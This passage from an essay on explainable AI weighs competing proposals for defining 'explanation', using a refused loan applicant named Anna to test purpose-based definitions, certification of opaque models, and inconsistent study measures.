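Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, argue that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage. They draw on a theory from the social study of technology that different groups interpret a new technology differently until one interpretation becomes standard. They warn that settling on one interpretation too early can stifle innovation and lead to premature conclusions. For example, developers might have fixed a definition based on feature weights before anyone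 asked what applicants needed.

But lenders have to write letters now, and courts have to judge them. Until there is a standard, each lender in effect sets its own, so leaving the question open isn't neutral between the lender and Anna. The phrase "at this stage" also includes no test for when the stage is over. A regulator could reduce the risk of setting a standard too early by limiting it to a single purpose and reviewing it after a few years.

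Gilpin and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* that the explanations systems produce don't match the ones people need because there is no agreement on what the word means. They would base the requirements for an explanation on its function, what its user already knows, and what information is available. The available information matters for Anna's lender, which may have no human reason to give for a weight that a training program set.

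Gilpin and colleagues also want researchers to develop metrics for the usefulness of explanations, but this is hard to reconcile with the idea that "explanation" isn't a technical term. To build a metric, researchers must state what it measures. Once they have specified a function, a user and a way of scoring the result, they have defined a technical term, whatever they call it. Courts can apply an undefined word case by case, as the Court of Justice did with "meaningful information". But this is slow, and CK waited six years between rulings.

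### A separate definition for each purpose

Moshkovitz and colleagues found formal definitions in only about one in nine of the papers they surveyed. They want each paper to define its goal precisely and make claims that an experiment could refute. Their example to follow is research on counterfactuals, where other researchers can check whether a program has found the smallest feasible change. With LIME, by contrast, nobody has specified what the choice of "close" variations is meant to control. Even "faithful" is tested in several ways. Researchers may scramble the model's parameters, alter its inputs or retrain it, and the same method can pass one test and fail another.

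Moshkovitz and colleagues think that producing more explanation methods without a clear sign of progress will probably add to the confusion. They are replying to people who expect agreement to emerge by itself, because deep learning also worked long before anyone had a theory of it. They argue that deep learning had such a sign, since predictions measurably improved, and that research on explanations has nothing comparable.

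For Anna's lender, definitions by purpose might look like this:

| Purpose | What a good explanation enables the recipient to do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | Find a mistake in the data or the rule | Plant mistakes in sample applications and count how many people find them |
| Get a different result | Make a change that leads to approval | Follow applicants who make the change and count the approvals |
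| Repair the model | Locate a fault | Build a known fault into the model and time the developers |
| Decide whether to rely on it | Accept right outputs and reject wrong ones | Compare loan officers' decisions with and without the explanation |

The second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues was a test of the last kind, and neither rules nor similar cases passed it.

A precise definition can still be the wrong one. The income of €42,500 was precisely defined, but it was bad advice if Anna had to change jobs to earn it. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly faithful counterfactual is useless if it requires people to change their age or race. This is a reason to define success by what happens to the recipient, as in the table, rather than by what the program outputs.

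Separate definitions also make the lender's letter harder to write, because it has to send Anna one letter without knowing her purpose, and a letter that does well on one test may do badly on another. Including everything may not help, since Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit from combining four forms. The lender could send a short letter and let her ask for more, much as doctors could with MYCIN.

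The proposal is closer to a single definition than it first appears, because each row of the table fills in the same sentence, "An explanation enables a certain person to do a certain thing." Moshkovitz and colleagues also think faithfulness is necessary in most cases, whatever the purpose. Their main exception is a user who only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output.

### Giving up on explaining opaque models

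In a position paper, Afroogh and colleagues say they think better definitions won't fix post-hoc explanations of opaque models. They limit this claim to explanations meant mainly to give users an appropriate level of trust. They don't object to interpretable models or to tools that help developers find bugs.

Their central argument is that an explanation of a large neural network can be faithful or simple, but not both, which is much the same dilemma as with traces. They would rather have experts test a model's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify the model if it does well. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades based on clinical trials, although nobody fully understands how it works.

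In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's advice together with explanations. The explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. Because the drop includes the harm done by the biased advice itself, it is evidence that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians, but not that the explanations caused the harm.

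The dilemma leaves out the partial but true explanations that Freiesleben and König defend. If a neural network approves Anna's application when the debt is changed to €5,000, the lender can truthfully tell her so, however complex the network is.

Certification also wouldn't answer Anna's question. Patients mostly want to know whether paracetamol is safe and usually works, and trials can establish that. But Anna couldn't learn anything about her own refusal from trials of a credit model, or from the track records that Huang and Grote discuss. Even if the lender was right to refuse her, she would still want to know what would change the result, although Afroogh and colleagues write that nobody would need explanations from a system that was always right. European law entitles her to an explanation whether or not the refusal was right. The lender could satisfy both the law and Afroogh and colleagues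 by keeping its formula, since their criticism doesn't apply to interpretable models.

### What disagreement costs

Without agreed definitions, researchers can easily give one name to different things. The "case-based" explanations that Binns and colleagues tested described one earlier person, and participants who could compare the forms liked them least. Dodge and colleagues also found slight evidence that people considered "case-based" explanations less fair than some others. But their data often contained people with exactly the same features, and their program then reported the percentage of those people who had the predicted outcome, which is a statistic about a group rather than a similar case. The two results therefore can't simply be combined as evidence against explanations that use similar cases.

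Studies also measure understanding differently. Binns and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made", while Hase and Bansal tested whether participants could predict outputs. Van der Waa and colleagues used both kinds of measure and found them unrelated, so a form of explanation could succeed in one study and fail in another even if both were done correctly. A fall in fairness ratings is also hard to interpret. Dodge and colleagues could count it as a success when race had changed the prediction. Binns and colleagues had invented their cases and explanations, so they had no real model to show whether a lower rating was deserved.

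The lender can benefit from this confusion. It could try several forms on its customers, keep whichever produced the fewest complaints, and truthfully report that it had tested its explanations on users. Anna would probably not notice, because in the study by Binns and colleagues, people who saw only one form gave similar ratings whichever form it was. The lender might do best with a general description of its model. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, general explanations made people who already trusted such software more confident that its predictions were fair, but were worse at exposing cases where race had decided the result.
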